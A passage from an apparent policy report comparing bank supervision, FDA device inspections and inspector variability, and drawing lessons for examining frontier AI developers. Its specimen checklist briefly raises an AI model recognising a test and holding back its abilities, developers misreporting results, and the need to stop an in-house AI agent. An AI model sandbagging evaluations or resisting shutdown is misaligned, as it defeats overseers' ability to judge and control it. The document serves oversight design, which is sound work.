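Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used the time records of Federal Reserve staff for about 770 bank holding companies between 1998 and 2014. In their model, the chance that a bank is in distress next year is

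Φ(risk − γ × [log(hours) − α × log(assets)])

Here Φ is the normal curve that turns a score into a probability, γ measures how much supervision helps, and α measures how much more work a larger bank takes. To estimate γ, they used three reasons why a bank might get extra hours or lose them:

- Staff in its Federal Reserve district were busy with other banks.
- It was one of the largest banks in its district, which brought 86% more hours than its size and rating would predict.
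- It was a small, sound bank that had just had its examination, and so was due less attention the next year.

Doubling examiners' hours lowered a bank's chance of "severe stress" in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. The reduction was about 8 percentage points for the riskiest banks. The estimated effect almost disappeared without a correction for how examiners choose which banks to examine.

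"Severe stress" means failure or a rating of 4 or 5. Supervisors assign the ratings, so this measure partly reflects their opinion. The result for low profits, which does not depend on that opinion, is similar in size, at about 2 points from a base of 10%. The estimated reduction in failure is 1 point from a base of 0.5%. That estimate can't be literally correct, because a probability can't fall below zero, and it probably reflects how few banks in the sample failed.

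The study is more useful for its account of trade-offs. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half and shifted attention towards large banks. Hours at banks with less than $10 billion in assets fell by more than 20%, after adjusting for size and rating. The model implies that risk fell at the large banks but rose by more at the small ones, so average risk across all banks went up. The decision may still have been right, because one giant bank's failure can do far more damage than the failure of several small ones. Eisenbach and colleagues say they have not weighed one against the other. They also estimate α at about 0.6, so a bank with twice the assets needs only about one and a half times the hours for the same protection.

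A second study, *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016), matches the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks in other districts, where they do not rank among the largest. The five largest banks in a district receive 15 to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of the same size elsewhere, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog. These top-ranked banks had 15 to 25% lower shares of bad loans and steadier earnings than their matches, and they did not grow significantly more slowly or make less profit.

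That last result matters because companies often object that close supervision will hold them back. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other advantages of being the biggest bank in a district, such as weaker competition or a more valuable local reputation. They also couldn't observe how good the supervision was. Their study gives only limited independent support to the first study, because the first study borrowed the district ranking as one of its three sources of variation.

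The most dramatic evidence comes from September 1983, when the regional body that supervised thrifts in Texas, Arkansas and three neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice. Thrifts, or savings and loan associations, were lenders that mainly financed homes. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in the body's supervision division resigned rather than move, leaving two field agents to oversee almost 500 thrifts. In the thrift system, "examiners" were the accountants who checked the books, and "supervisors" were the officials who judged a thrift's soundness and asked for corrections. Most of those who left worked on the supervisory side, but examinations per thrift also fell by 28%, and many became visits of less than a day.

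Thrifts in the region then moved into riskier property lending. They raised its share of their assets by roughly 3.5 to 5 percentage points more, on average, than thrifts elsewhere under the same federal rules, and by the end of 1985 the difference was more than 7 points. The increase stopped in early 1986, when other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week wave of examinations. More of the region's thrifts later failed, and their failures cost the public insurance fund more.

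Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas and Missouri, two neighbouring states where oil mattered equally little, which counts against the Texas oil and property boom as the explanation. They found no such pattern among commercial banks in the region, which answered to other regulators. Of the three studies, this one has the most convincing evidence of cause and effect. But it shows what happened when supervision almost vanished, so it provides little evidence about the value of adding a few examiners to an agency that already functions. The thrifts were also unusually tempted to take risks because they had thin capital, insured deposits and new legal freedom to make risky loans.

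An agency can't use any of the three studies to decide which questions to ask. They measure hours or the presence of staff, so an hour spent on the wrong subject counts as much as any other.

### The pause in cyber examinations in May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit access to its Mythos model because people could use it for cyberattacks. It let a few companies, including JPMorgan Chase, test their own defences with the model first. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in Wall Street's leaders to warn them. In May, the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks, according to unnamed people familiar with the decision cited in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026).

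The regulators wanted to give banks time to strengthen their systems while both sides learned what the new models could do. JPMorgan's chief executive said the bank had hundreds of people working on the problem full time. An examination would have taken some of them away to answer document requests, and one planned before Mythos might have tested the bank against older attacks. The OCC was itself trying out Mythos at the time.

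But the pause also reduced formal scrutiny of banks' cyber defences just as the threat to them rose. A bank that was slow to repair the weaknesses Mythos had exposed would have had less reason to fear that an examiner would find out. The people who spoke to Noonan and colleagues said that examiners were still in contact with the banks on cyber issues and that a delay was not a reduction in oversight. That could well be true, but outsiders can't check it, because the OCC declined to comment, the Federal Reserve had no immediate comment, and the report gives neither the number of paused examinations nor a date for resuming them. By June, examiners were asking about the banks' own use of AI, but those questions mostly concerned a different risk.

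As a middle course, examiners could have postponed the long examinations and asked each large bank which serious weaknesses it had found and which were still open. That would have been a small horizontal review, the kind of work the Federal Reserve was cutting back.

### Choosing what to examine at a frontier developer

With only three to six US companies at the frontier, an AI supervisor could plan to examine all of them every year, rather than choosing among firms as the FDA does. But if one team of twelve spent as long on each developer as bank examiners spend on a large examination, five developers would take 30 to 60 weeks. The team might then have no time for anything unexpected.

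Risk scores would help AI examiners less than they help examiners in older fields, at least at first. A bank's rating rests on earlier examinations, and a medical device plant has a record of recalls. No AI developer has a comparable history, and a new dangerous capability has none. Size is also a weaker guide. A bank's assets give a fair idea of how much damage its failure would do, but the revenue and computing thresholds in the AI laws only roughly track what a model can do. A developer with modest sales could train a very capable model and keep it in-house.

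The harder choice is whether to examine the developer as a whole or a single model. A review of the developer would cover security, internal use of models and who has the authority to stop a release. Its findings would stay useful when the company replaced its models, but a company with good procedures can still misjudge one model. Examining a single model gives firmer evidence about that model, but the company may have replaced it by the time the examiners finish.

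The third option is to follow one capability across every developer, which is called a horizontal review. Suppose one company reports that its new model can break into corporate networks. Within weeks, examiners could ask all the others whether any of their models, released or not, can do the same, and how they know. With so few firms, this would take few resources. It could also catch the hypothetical unreleased model from the first section. But examiners can only follow capabilities that somebody has already thought of. A reasonable plan would probably combine a yearly review of each developer with short capability reviews, and reserve some staff for the capability reviews.

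The bank studies support the idea that companies take more risk when nobody is watching. Their estimates can't be applied to AI, because they rest on years of data about loans, earnings and ratings at hundreds of banks. AI has only half a dozen developers and, so far, no catastrophes, so similar studies aren't possible. A single disaster wouldn't show whether oversight works either. Liberty Street Economics (2016) points out in another post that even a prudent, well-supervised bank can fail through bad luck, so one failure is almost no evidence of how well the supervisors did their job.

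Bank supervision is a better guide to what happens when examiners shift their attention from some firms to others. After 2008, supervisors watched the biggest banks more closely, partly by giving smaller banks less attention. An AI agency with few examiners will be tempted to spend most of their time on the leading developer, and a company some months behind could then reach the same dangerous capability with much less scrutiny.

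## Inspection manuals and checklists: medical device makers

The FDA's manual for investigators shapes most of what happens in an inspection of a device plant. From October 1999, investigators used the Quality System Inspection Technique (QSIT), a public handbook of numbered checks. A quality system is a firm's procedures for designing, making and monitoring its products. On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced QSIT with Compliance Program 7382.850, which gives investigators more choice and lets them read records that had been off limits. Congress did not change the FDA's inspection powers for the switch.

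### A week under the Quality System Inspection Technique

The FDA created the Quality System Inspection Technique (QSIT) because its resources were shrinking while device makers grew in number and their technology became more complex, according to *Validation of FDA's New Quality System Inspection Technique*, an article in the trade magazine MD&DI. Investigators had often started from a defect and worked backwards through a firm's records. The QSIT handbook, *Guide to Inspections of Quality Systems* (1999), told them to work from the top down, first checking that the firm had a suitable written procedure and then sampling records to see whether staff followed it. The guide had 38 numbered objectives for four main parts of the quality system and allowed about a day for each part.

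Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, and hospitals have complained that some pumps deliver too much. A QSIT inspection would have gone roughly as follows:

1. **Management controls.** The investigator confirms that the firm has a quality policy, regular internal audits and a named manager in charge of the quality system. Employees on a break may have to say whether they know of the policy.
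2. **Design controls.** The investigator picks one design project, such as the newest pump, and follows it from start to finish. Did the engineers write down what the pump had to do, set the pass marks before testing it, and analyse its risks? Did someone without direct responsibility for the work review it?
3. **Corrective and preventive action.** The investigator checks whether the firm compares complaints with service records and test failures, looks for the root cause, and confirms that its remedy worked. The overdoses should come up here.
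4. **Production and process controls.** The investigator chooses one manufacturing process, preferably a risky or troubled one, watches it on the shop floor and compares production records with the approved instructions.
5. **Management again.** The investigator considers whether the findings elsewhere show that senior managers are neglecting the system.

The quality system had three other parts, covering documents, equipment and materials. Investigators looked at these only when their review of one of the four main parts led to them.

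For sampling, the guide had one table for 95% confidence and another for 99%, and suggested the stricter one for life-supporting devices. Such tables are based on the probability that a random sample of n records contains no faulty ones, which is (1 − p)^n if a fraction p of all the records is faulty. With one record in ten faulty, a sample of 29 would look clean less than 5% of the time, and a sample of 44 less than 1% of the time. So 29 clean pump records would make it unlikely that a tenth or more were faulty, but would not show that the records were true.

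Investigators could not read the results of internal audits, supplier audits or management reviews. They could see the procedures and the dates, and had to infer the rest. For example, if a serious problem existed both before and after the last internal audit, the FDA told them to look critically at how the firm conducted its audits.

At the end of an inspection, the investigator gives the firm a Form 483, which lists significant observations with the most serious first. Managers can add their promised corrections to the form, and should send a written plan within 15 business days. FDA's new manual, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the text of Compliance Program 7382.850, still uses the form and requires it to carry a warning that the observations are "not an exhaustive listing of objectionable conditions". A short list therefore does not mean that everything else is in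 order.

### What changed in February 2026

The new manual accompanies the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR), in which the FDA adopted ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems.

| Subject | QSIT | Compliance Program 7382.850 |
|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Management, design, corrective action, production | Management, design, change control, measurement and improvement, purchasing, production |
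| Order | Begins and ends with management | Any order |
| Source of the questions | Numbered objectives | The product's risks, with a minimum from every area |
| Choice of records | Random samples where possible, sized from tables | The investigator's judgment of risk |
| Audit and management review results | Closed | Open |
| Whether a design is safe | Not for the Form 483 | Not for the Form 483 |

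The six areas contain 54 "elements", such as complaint handling and software validation. On most visits to a plant with a satisfactory record, the investigator must cover at least one element in each area, so six of the 54 can be enough. A first inspection, or one before the FDA approves a high-risk device, has a fixed minimum of 22 elements, plus one for sterile products. Investigators also check four other duties where they apply, including reporting injuries and recalls.

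Before arriving at the pump maker, an investigator would read injury reports, recalls and complaints, and then, the firm's risk file. The overdose complaints might lead the investigator to examine software validation in the design area and complaint handling in the measurement area. This is a more direct route to the problem than following QSIT's numbered objectives. But because the firm writes the risk file, it may omit a hazard that the firm has overlooked. The FDA partly guards against this by having investigators consult outside sources, and by listing underestimated or outdated risk information among its examples of serious deficiencies.

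At an online town hall in April, the FDA (2026) confirmed that investigators no longer use statistical sampling plans. A search guided by risk should find a suspected problem faster, although much depends on the investigator's experience. The drawback is that 29 clean records chosen by judgment do not support the calculation that 29 random ones did.

After the inspection, the FDA puts the firm in one of three classes: no action, voluntary action or official action. Investigators' offices should initially choose official action for serious, systemic or repeated failures that have harmed patients or may put them at significant risk. The manual's examples include:

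- failing to correct a significant problem from an earlier inspection
- distributing faulty products that may injure someone, without an effective remedy
- having no process for managing product risks
- changing a device in a way that appears to need new permission from the FDA.

Specialists at the FDA's device centre then weigh the firm's history, its product data and its promises before they decide. If a firm repeatedly corrects problems and then relapses, the FDA may ask for yearly audits by an outside expert for up to two years, and may ask the chief executive to certify personally that the firm has made the corrections.

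### How much the manual decided

The old ban on reading audit results came from the FDA's own regulation and policy. Section 704, the law that lets investigators into the plant, did not require it. The FDA left the ban out of its new regulation. Under the current manual, investigators should cover internal audits and management reviews in every first inspection and every inspection before approval. On other visits, whether they cover them depends on the risks they are following. If a design fault led to a major recall, for example, an investigator might check how the firm audited its design work. The FDA also said that records from before February 2026 are open to inspection.

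Findings soon changed too. FDA Law Blog's *The QMSR is Here* reports that risk management became the most common subject of Form 483 citations, with more than 20% of the total. The first two warning letters under the new regulation both cited risk management, and both followed inspections held almost immediately after the switch. The law firm Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) shows what had been usual under the old regulation. Of seventeen letters it reviewed for early 2026, nine cited corrective action and seven cited design controls. It also lists both subjects among the most common quality system violations in late 2025.

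Device makers are very unlikely to have become so much worse at managing risk within a few months. But the regulation changed on the same day as the manual, and the old regulation had required risk analysis mainly as part of design. Nobody can say how much of the shift came from the new regulation and how much from the new manual.

The introduction of QSIT in 1999 is a cleaner test because the underlying regulation, in force since 1997, did not change. QSIT inspections began and ended with management. In early FDA figures, four of their ten most common Form 483 items concerned management, compared with none of the ten most common from other inspections. Top-ten lists are crude evidence, but these suggest that a manual can change what investigators find even when the legal requirements stay the same.

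### What a sound quality system proves about a device

Quality system inspectors check whether a firm has good procedures and follows them, while premarket reviewers assess whether a particular product is safe and effective enough to sell. The FDA can refuse to approve a device in its highest-risk class if the manufacturer's quality system is inadequate, and it normally plans another inspection eight to twelve months after approval.

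Investigators must not use Form 483 to criticise the safety of a design. They may write that the pump maker failed to follow its own design procedures. If the firm followed those procedures but chose an alarm too quiet for a hospital ward, the investigators have to collect the evidence and pass it to the FDA's product reviewers. The pump could pass every test because the engineers had set the required alarm volume too low, and the factory would then build the same fault into every pump.

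Recall data support this distinction. In 1990 Congress let the FDA add design controls to its manufacturing rules, after findings that faulty design had caused a significant proportion of recalls despite good factory procedures.

More recent data cover devices that use AI, such as software that reads medical scans. Nearly all of them reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, a procedure that does not require prospective testing on people, as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted 43 recalls among 903 such devices, or 4.8%, with a median of 1.2 years between authorisation and recall. Only 13 of the 43 had reported studies of their clinical performance. That number means little by itself, but *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial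 Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information about such studies was one of the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall.

Evidence about the product therefore seems to matter regardless of the firm's procedures. Recalls are an awkward measure of safety, though. GAO found that manufacturers nearly always spot the problem themselves, so a recall can mean that a quality system worked, and a firm that ignores complaints may have fewer recalls than a careful one. One can reasonably conclude from a sound quality system only that the firm will probably make what it designed and notice when something goes wrong, not that the design was good.

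### Inspection findings about AI

Few findings about AI have been published, and most concern ordinary failures. Hogan Lovells' *Complying with FDA GMP rules for AI-enabled diagnostic devices* describes a warning letter to a company that sold an AI diagnostic device without authorisation. The company had wrongly claimed an exemption and had not developed significant portions of the required quality system. RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP, marketing authorization, and clinical trial violations* reports that the FDA also sent a letter to Beta Bionics, whose software sets insulin doses, over its corrective action procedures and reporting of device problems.

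In *What You're Not Told by AI*, Hubmayr describes a Michigan drug manufacturer that had not validated its manufacturing process. When investigators asked why, the company answered that "the AI never told us it was required". The resulting letter, in April 2026, was the FDA's first to cite inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing.

Investigators could identify these problems using existing quality rules. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning can see that a procedure is missing. Investigators would have needed different skills to discover that a diagnostic model with complete paperwork performed badly on patients unlike those in its training data.

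### Whether checklists help

A shared checklist makes investigators less likely to forget something important and helps firms know what to expect. The best evidence that checklists prevent omissions comes from surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. But in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals, although the hospitals reported using their checklists in nearly all operations. One plausible explanation is that some teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks properly.

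QSIT was an unusually detailed list. Medtech Insight's *FDA Investigators Play Fast And Loose With Quality System Inspection Technique* notes that the FDA had no equally prescriptive method for food or drugs. But experts told the publication that investigators often departed from QSIT, so a detailed manual doesn't guarantee that two firms will face the same inspection.

*Regulating Aged Care* (2007), by John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, is a study of nursing home inspection in Australia, England and the United States. It uses "ritualism" to mean going through the accepted motions of regulation while losing sight of its purpose. American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards to check, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad ones, such as whether a home felt homelike. The Australians nevertheless agreed with one another more. Nobody can keep 500 standards in mind,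 so each American inspector concentrated on some and neglected others. Adding items to a list to make inspection more consistent can therefore make it less so.

Broad standards are workable in nursing homes because inspectors can talk to residents and see how they live. An AI examiner who wants to know whether a model could help with a future attack has no such people to ask, so the comparison is limited.

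Device makers prepare for the manual. Mullen and Baumhardt (2026), in *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR*, advise them to hold mock audits under the new method. That may be useful, since mock audits can uncover real faults. A greater risk is that firms will write their internal audits for the investigator. Mullen and Baumhardt wonder whether the FDA's wider access to audit reports will make them less detailed or less open. There is little evidence on this yet, and ISO auditors could already read these records at many US companies. But if auditors do become more guarded, the reports will be less useful to the FDA.

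### A specimen checklist for a frontier developer

The following list is illustrative and does not come from any agency. An EU examiner could draw similar questions from the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary document on how to meet the AI Act's duties.

| Question | What the examiner would see | Hazard | How far the check reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the list of models match the records of large training runs? | Inventory and computing logs | An undisclosed in-house model | Directly, if the logs are complete |
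| Did staff set danger thresholds before testing the newest model? | Dated test plan and results | Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Paperwork only |
| Can staff repeat one of those tests now? | A live test | Misreported results | Directly, for that test |
| Could the model recognise a test and hold back? | The developer's analysis | A hidden capability | Paperwork only |
| Who copied the model's weights in the last three months? | Access logs | Theft | Directly, for copying that the logs record |
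| Which safety objection last changed a release? | Review file and interviews | Ignored warnings | Paperwork and testimony |
| Can staff stop an AI agent that is working in-house? | A live shutdown | Loss of control | Directly, for that agent under those conditions |

The most serious hazards are mostly in the "paperwork only" rows. A developer could have a dated test plan, a full set of results and a thoughtful analysis of whether its model performed below its ability in testing, and still be wrong about what the model can do. An FDA investigator faced with similar records can turn to the agency's product reviewers. California and New York have no equivalent reviewers, and the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model only under the conditions in Article 92.

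The production part of a device inspection would matter much less at an AI developer. A factory can make a good pump and a bad one from the same design, but copies of a model's weights are identical. Most of a model's danger comes from its design and training, and design is where device investigators have to leave the final judgment to someone else. The checks on complaints, suppliers, changes and internal audits would carry over better. A frontier developer also has to investigate incidents, and may change a model's safeguards several times a year.

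The FDA's rule on when investigators can inspect design records would be dangerous to copy. They can do so only after the firm has made the device or taken a step such as applying for permission to sell it or asking an ethics board to approve a clinical study. If an AI law tied access to similar steps towards the market, an examiner might have no right to see the file on a model that a developer used only in-house.

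An AI agency could reduce rehearsed answers by combining a short public list with questions the examiner chooses, much as the FDA's new manual does. It should probably also keep random sampling. Examiners could draw test transcripts at random and read them for signs of a dangerous capability, but they would need far larger samples than QSIT used. If a model gave real help with a weapon in one transcript out of a thousand, an examiner would have to read about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding an example.

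## How much depends on the individual examiner

Two investigators can inspect the same plant with the same manual and record different problems. The manual lists what to check, but each investigator decides how closely to look and whether a fault is serious enough to record. Agencies seldom learn how often their staff would disagree, because they seldom send two people to judge the same thing separately.

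*Government Under Review* (Ho and Elias, 2016) describes an experiment that began in 2014 in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Half of the county's food safety inspectors, chosen at random, spent one day a week for sixteen weeks inspecting with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections and independently scored health code violations. They disagreed nearly 60% of the time, even though they were looking at identical conditions.

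That is a high figure for restaurant kitchens, where an inspector can see or measure many of the things that matter. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, reports that the inspectors disagreed about how large a risk was and how the code applied to a particular case. The FDA's model food code is nearly 800 pages long, which may be part of the problem, as length seems to have been for American nursing home inspectors.

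### The same bank under two agencies

No bank regulator appears to have run a trial like this, but US law has produced something close to one. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns at most state-chartered banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, and a bank cannot choose whose turn it is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare each bank's federal ratings with its state ratings, drawing on 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010.

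On the five-point rating scale, federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did. Ratings seldom change, so even this small gap is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's ratings over time. A gap of this size would arise if federal examiners gave a rating one step worse in roughly one examination out of ten. Federal agencies made 62% of the downgrades and state agencies made 55% of the upgrades, so the states partly undid what federal examiners had done at the previous examination. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

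Banks leave the alternating scheme once their rating falls to 3 or worse, so these figures don't show how far the agencies disagree about a bank in serious trouble. The study also compares agencies rather than individual examiners, and two federal examiners might differ by more or less than the agencies do.

The disagreement probably did harm. A bank was 40% more likely to end up in severe difficulty later if its federal ratings had been harsher than its state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove cause and effect. They also found that banks received better ratings after they switched from having both agencies at every examination to having them take turns, compared with similar banks whose oversight had not changed. Alternation avoided duplicate examinations, but it seems to have made supervision milder.

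### Local jobs, training and experience

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether state examiners were lenient because they worried about the local economy, lacked resources or were corrupt. The local economy mattered most. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was around 50% wider. State examiners were most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble, presumably because closing a bank or restraining its lending leads to local job losses.

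Expertise mattered too. Ratings were closer to the federal ones in states that spent a larger share of their budget on training and in states where more examiners had over five years' experience. The number of examiners per bank and the agency's budget relative to the assets it supervised made no detectable difference. Extra staff can still be useful, as the study of supervisory hours by Eisenbach and colleagues suggests, but adding them did not by itself make state examiners stricter.

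### Tired inspectors and familiar plants

Results also depend on when the inspector arrives and what the previous inspection found. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, estimated that food safety inspectors cite 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and about 5% fewer when an inspection risks running past their usual finishing time. A restaurant visited fourth, near the end of the shift, would therefore receive about 14% fewer citations than if the inspector had gone there first. Ibanez and Toffel checked that inspectors were not leaving the cleaner places until last. They also found that each violation at one establishment raises the count at the next, unrelated one by about 1.5%.

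The published version of the study covers 12,017 inspections. Food Safety Magazine's *Food Safety Inspection Scheduling Can Positively Impact Foodborne Illness Rates* reports a sample of 86 inspectors and 3,399 establishments in three states. An average inspection produced 2.4 citations, so inspectors miss about one violation for every three late fourth visits. That effect is small compared with the disagreement in King County.

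The magazine also repeats an estimate that better schedules could prevent 19 million illnesses a year. Such estimates require a way to convert violations into illnesses. Ibanez and Toffel's *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* bases its conversion on research on Los Angeles restaurants, in which a 5% improvement in compliance went with a 20% fall in hospital admissions. The effect of scheduling on citations is much better established than its effect on health.

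Familiarity is a different problem, and it develops over years. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality*, followed FDA investigators as they returned to the same medical device plants. The sample covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years, according to the journal publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). The result of an investigator's first inspection predicted later recalls well, but the results became unreliable as the same person kept returning. The recall rate was 21% higher after a second visit than after a first, and 57% higher after a third, whatever the investigator had concluded.

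One of the researchers, Enno Siemsen, suggests that plants relax their standards once managers know the investigator. But investigators returned more often to plants whose products needed the FDA's strictest form of approval, and such plants might have had more recalls anyway. Ball and colleagues adjusted for product type and past recalls, which reduces but does not remove this problem. Returning investigators were no less likely to classify a plant as needing official action, so familiarity does not seem to have made them openly lenient. They may have stopped noticing certain faults, or the plants may have learned what the investigators usually checked.

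The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality* separates 1,570 repeat visits by whether a colleague had inspected the plant since the investigator's previous visit. In 1,147 cases no colleague had, and the recall rate rose with these visits. In the other 423 a colleague had, and each such visit was associated with a recall rate about 40% lower. Knowing a plant well seems to help, provided that somebody else has inspected it in the meantime.

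### Capture and the prospect of an industry job

Regulatory capture could explain some of this leniency. In its crudest form, an official goes easy on a firm in exchange for a later job. But job prospects can also reward strictness. Banks hire former examiners because they know the rules and what examiners look for, and that knowledge is worth more when enforcement is tough. Economists call this "regulatory schooling", and Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* explains it.

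The two theories make different predictions about when officials leave. If regulators got industry jobs by being lenient, fewer should move to industry while their agencies are being strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found instead that more people both left and joined US banking regulation during periods of intense enforcement. This counts against a simple exchange of leniency for jobs, though not decisively, because banks under pressure from regulators may need compliance staff badly enough to hire any former examiner, including a lenient one.

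Agarwal and colleagues studied the question using the online CVs of state examiners. States where more examiners went on to jobs in finance were stricter, which is again the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were trading leniency for jobs. However, they used the same figure to measure how good the examiners were. Able examiners may be both strict and easy to employ, which could hide a smaller number who traded favours.

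In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. But in the article they published in 2014, they found no support for self-interest as a reason for leniency.

Investors value former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* examined appointments at financial firms between 2001 and 2015. It found that a firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to its industry, on the day it announced that it was hiring a former regulator. The rise was 0.8% when the hire was a board member or one of the three most senior executives, while other changes among the top three executives brought no such gain. It isn't possible to tell from the share price whether investors expected favours from the agency or were pleased that the firm had gained expertise.

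On balance, the banking evidence suggests that examiners do not commonly trade leniency for jobs. It is much weaker evidence against softer kinds of capture, such as a state official sparing a bank to protect local employment. The official gains nothing personally, but the bank still benefits. None of these studies follows individual examiners while they review a firm they hope to work for.

### What the remedies cost

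*Does Peer Review Work* (Ho, 2017) reports the results of the King County trial. Outside experts are another possible check. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) describes a test of this at the US patent office, where 336 scientists agreed to comment on applications.

| Remedy | Kind of evidence | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired inspections, with training on the most confusing rules | Randomised trial by Ho | 17 to 19% more violations cited, with less variation between inspectors | One day a week per inspector for sixteen weeks |
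| A new investigator for every visit | Projection by Ball and colleagues from past inspections | About 100 fewer device recalls a year, a fall of 20% | $800,000 in extra travel |
| Advice from outside scientists | Randomised trial by Ho and Ouellette | More searching of the scientific literature and fewer patents granted at the first decision, but weaker effects than expected | Much higher than expected |
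| More spending on training | Comparison of state bank agencies by Agarwal and colleagues | Ratings somewhat closer to the federal ones | A larger share of the budget; no dollar estimate |
| Changes to inspectors' schedules | Projection by Ibanez and Toffel from past inspections | 11% more violations cited in the best case | Often none |

The King County result is the most reliable of these. Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors carried out alone, so the change lasted when no colleague was watching. According to Stanford Lawyer, the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, which is why results became more consistent as well as stricter. The county has since made peer review standard practice. The trial combined pairing with extra training, so it's unclear which caused the change, and citations measure food safety only indirectly. If a pair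 covers as many restaurants as one inspector would alone, the scheme takes about a tenth of each participant's working week.

Rotation looks very cheap, at roughly $8,000 per recall avoided if both figures in the projection are annual. But nobody has tested it in the field, and the estimate assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls. A milder rule, that no investigator may inspect the same plant twice in a row, would keep some of the knowledge that full rotation loses. The appendix data on investigators who returned to a plant after a colleague's visit give some reason to prefer this rule.

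### Examiners for frontier AI

An AI agency would first struggle to find qualified examiners. Many of the people who can judge a capability evaluation (a test of what a model can do) work for developers or for organisations that depend on developers for access. Developers can pay such people more than a government can, and agencies such as the FDIC and the FDA have recently been cutting staff.

Training examiners also takes time. If it took as long as it can take to train the FDA's clinical research investigators, a frontier developer could replace its models several times before a new examiner was ready. The agency might then lose the people it had trained. Lucca and colleagues found that employees were staying at bank regulators for shorter periods, especially employees with more education.

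The reassuring evidence about job prospects in banking may not apply to AI. A bank examiner who annoys one bank can apply to thousands of others. An AI examiner has perhaps half a dozen frontier developers to choose from, and might reasonably fear that being strict with one would rule out a large share of future jobs. Developers would still want to hire people who understood the rules, so regulatory schooling could operate here too, but the risk of capture is probably greater than in banking. Outside experts could fill some staffing gaps, and the EU has independence rules for those it appoints, but the patent trial suggests that such advice can cost more and change less than its supporters expect.

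Officials may also hesitate to restrain an industry their own economy depends on. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 against companies that employ many people and pay taxes in the state. EU officials mostly oversee American developers and have less reason to protect those companies' jobs, although they will face other political pressures. We can't tell from the bank data how strong this effect would be for AI, but the data are a reason to watch for it in a downturn, when a developer short of money may be tempted to cut its safety work.

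There are so few developers that an examiner who could never return to the same company would run out of companies after five or six reviews. An agency could more easily bar examiners from leading two consecutive reviews of the same developer. Even that rule would work poorly if examiners watched a company continuously, as they do the largest banks, because there would be no separate reviews to alternate. The agency could then bring in an examiner from the team that covers another developer to repeat part of the work.

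Fatigue could matter more in AI examinations than in restaurant inspections, because so much of the work is reading. An examiner who reads 3,000 random test transcripts and never misses anything has a 95% chance of catching a danger that appears in one transcript in a thousand. If the examiner overlooks one dangerous transcript in five, the chance falls to 91%, and getting back to 95% takes about 3,750 transcripts. An agency could measure how often its examiners miss dangerous transcripts by slipping known examples into the pile and counting how many they catch. It could also limit how many transcripts anyone reads in a day, which would cost little.

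Some disagreement would remain even among rested, independent experts. Suppose an unreleased model breaks into a practice network in three attempts out of ten. One examiner calls this a dangerous capability, and another sees a model that usually fails. Part of their dispute comes from a shortage of data. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7% to 65%. Thirty successes in a hundred would narrow it to between 21% and 40%, so more runs could settle much of this part of the dispute. More runs would not show whether real defenders would have noticed the intruder, or how much better the model would do with tools that a criminal might add. Two competent examiners can disagree about those questions even if both have examined the model well.

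Peer review could do some harm if an agency treated agreement as the goal. King County's inspectors had a code to consult when they differed, but there may be no settled standard for a new capability, and two examiners who talk each other into a shared view may both be wrong. Examiners should probably write down their conclusions before comparing them. If they still differ, the agency could keep both opinions on file and ask the developer for the test that would best decide between them.

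## What turns a finding into a required correction

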